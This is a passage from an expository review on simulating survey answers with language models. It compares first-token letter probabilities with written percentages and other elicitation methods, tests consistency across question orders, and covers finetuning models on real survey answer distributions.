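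Any survey simulation should therefore have to beat an even split. Chen and colleagues compared models with 100 people's judgments about pairs of sentences, averaging over all six orders of the three options. Adding four human explanations to the prompt, each with the option its writer chose, cut Mixtral's divergence from 0.43 to 0.22, compared with 0.36 for an even split.

### Letter probabilities against other methods

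*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from a model. Each prompt described a real respondent and asked for that person's answer. The data included the votes of 4,270 people in the 2016 US election, 1,976 in the 2017 German election and 6,771 in the 2025 German election, along with 500 people's answers to seven Pew questions. Ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters produced 32 million simulated answers.

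The team scored how well each method predicted individuals and how well the combined predictions matched groups, such as women or the residents of one state. The table gives each method's advantage over first-token probabilities, in standard deviations, after allowing for the survey, the model and the option format:

| Method | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0 | 0 |
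| First token, with only the options permitted | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| One option in a fixed format | 1.54 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning, then one option in a fixed format | 1.58 | 1.09 |
| Written percentages for all options | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| Free text, which the model then classifies | 1.44 | 0.88 |
| Free text, which the model turns into percentages | 1.27 | 1.10 |

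First-token probabilities ranked last at predicting individuals' answers and practically tied for last at predicting those of groups. Prefilling improved the match with groups, but it still did worse than the methods that use written answers. First-token answers also changed more when the team reversed the order of the options or replaced their letters with full names. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between these versions was 0.27 for first-token answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.74 when the model wrote one option in a fixed format and 0.76 when it wrote free text that was then classified.

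These averages combine surveys with very different results. For groups in the 2016 US election, no method was significantly better than first-token probabilities. In the German elections, which had nine or ten options, the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match people's answers was 22 and 30 percentage points lower with written percentages. The comparison also covers more than letters, because in half of the prompts the options had no labels and the first token came from a name such as "Clinton".

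The instructions may also have put first-token probabilities at a disadvantage. The model had to predict one person's response, and the best single prediction is the most likely option, even if many similar people would choose another. A model that follows this instruction well can therefore put nearly all its probability on one option. When asked for percentages, the model has to estimate directly how answers are spread across the options.

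*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured this difference on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. Three open models were told to answer as a typical member of each country or region. The letter distributions had an alignment of 0.77 to 0.80 with people's answers, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 for written percentages. The top answers were about equally good under both methods, so the gap in alignment came mainly from the spread. On a scale where 0 is a single certain answer and 1 is an even split, the spread averaged 0.77 for people's answers, 0.17 to 0.51 for the letter distributions and 0.83 to 0.87 for the written percentages.

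The two methods gave different top answers on 37% of the questions, so a researcher who reports only the written percentages may describe opinions that the model wouldn't express if asked for one answer. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions, with the weight chosen so that the average's top answer usually matches the top letter. Over six models and three datasets, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%. It also made the predictions less accurate, raising their average distance from people's answers from 28.8% to 33.8%.

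Percentages that a model writes out have the same problem with evenly spread answers. When OLMo 3.1 32B was not told to imitate any country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its percentages among 66 countries and regions. The model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but people's answers in Mongolia were nearly evenly spread.

### Agreement with sampled replies and with people

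Option probabilities can match how often a model writes each answer without matching the share of people who give it. Jian and colleagues (2026) found that letter distributions on World Values Survey questions closely matched sampled replies. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, found large errors when they compared option probabilities with people's answers.

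Jian and colleagues also compared the letter distributions with people's answers to 160 questions, covering 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries. The average similarity ranged from 0.54 to 0.74 across nine models, far below the 0.98 for sampled replies. Accuracy was higher for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries. They found no consistent evidence that countries are harder to simulate when their demographic groups differ more from one another. This doesn't test the objection about even answers, since a country's groups can all be alike and each still be evenly divided.

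Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for every option. They don't say how Jev computes these probabilities, so the values may not come from letter logits. They gave Jev 20 two-option questions from five Pew surveys and asked for the probability that a randomly chosen respondent gave each answer. Some of its estimates were accurate, such as 32.0% for people with medical debt, where the survey figure was 30.0%. But it estimated that 57.0% saw men and women as similar in parenting, and the survey figure was 33.5%.

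Many simulations also depend on which answers occur together. To create a simulated person, a program can choose an answer to one question, add it to the prompt and use the model's probabilities for the next. This works only if those probabilities reflect how strongly the answers are related. Among men who said that traditional values described them well, Jev estimated that 16% would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, but the survey figure was 56%. For other men, Jev's estimate was 81% and the survey figure was 78%. Jev therefore exaggerated the difference between the two groups, which was 65 percentage points in its estimates and 22 in the survey.

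Reversing the order of the questions provides a test that needs no survey data. If a model's probabilities describe one possible population, the share of people with both a car loan and credit-card debt must come out the same either way:

```
P(both) = P(debt) × P(loan, given debt) = P(loan) × P(debt, given loan)
```

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a person having debt and 0.4 to a person with debt having a loan. The probability of having both is then 0.20. If the model also assigns 0.3 to a person having a loan and 0.5 to a person with a loan having debt, the probability of having both is 0.15, so the four probabilities can't all be correct for the same population.

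Wu and Xiao ran this test on two sets of three questions, keeping the first question fixed and swapping the other two. To make the two orders agree, 8.8% of the simulated population would have to change answers in the personal finance set and 11.9% in the race set. Whatever the true population is, at least one order must be wrong by at least half of these amounts. The actual errors on the race questions were much larger, at 30.7% for one order and 24.2% for the other. Predicting the two later answers separately gave an error of 23.1%, so adding the simulated answers to the prompt made the results worse.

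The overall error can also fall even when the estimate for the combination of answers that matters is poor. On the finance questions, adding simulated answers lowered the overall error from 15.3% to 13.5%, but the simulated share with both debts was 16.1%, compared with 28.0% in the survey. Checking each question separately would not reveal this mistake, because the survey totals for the two debts are consistent with any overlap from 0 to 40.6%.

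Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found related problems when models filled in whole census questionnaires, with each answer added to the next prompt. A simple classifier could distinguish the simulated questionnaires from real ones with over 90% accuracy for every model.

Even if a model accurately predicts that 60% of people choose an answer, it may be that 60% would always choose it, or that each person would choose it 60% of the time. Wu and Xiao point out that surveys with one answer per person can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a single letter distribution.

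### Finetuning on real survey answers

Researchers can also finetune a model so that its letter probabilities match the shares of people who chose each option. As Wagner and Abend explain, training a model to estimate a distribution usually means minimising the cross-entropy. For one survey question, this is

```
loss = − sum over options of (share of people choosing the option) × log p(option | letters)
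```

Like the pretraining loss, this loss is lowest when the probabilities match the shares. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another, gives the same result, because the two losses differ only by the entropy of people's answers, which training can't change.

For each letter, the loss changes with the logit at a rate of

```
p(option | letters) − share of people choosing the option
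```

Each training step therefore tends to lower the logits of letters that are too probable and raise those of letters that are too improbable. If a model gives A a probability of 0.99 and 40% of people chose A, training lowers A's probability even if A is the most popular answer. Ordinary finetuning on a test where A is the one right answer would push that probability towards 1.

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) applies this approach to the first-token distribution. Finetuning increased the average similarity between Llama 3 8B Instruct's distribution and people's answers by 34.3%. Models from three families reached similar accuracy after training. The models handled new countries fairly well but did worse on questions that were not in the training data, which seriously limits their use for predicting answers to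 questions that no survey has asked.

More varied training data may improve these predictions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) introduces SubPOP, a collection of survey results 6.5 times as large as earlier ones. Training on it reduced the Wasserstein distance between predicted and human answer distributions by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives. The tests included OpinionQA and covered survey topics and groups that were not in the training data.

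Finetuning makes the letter probabilities better estimates of how people answer, but they no longer show which opinions the original model reflected, which is what Santurkar and colleagues wanted to measure.

Matching the answer shares for each question also doesn't ensure that one simulated person's answers fit together. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) finetunes one model to estimate how often each answer occurs and another to estimate which answers occur together. It then adjusts the second model's combinations as little as possible until they agree with the first model's rates. On two surveys, this made the combinations of answers more realistic without lowering accuracy on single questions. The combinations still matched the surveys less well than a fresh sample of real respondents would.
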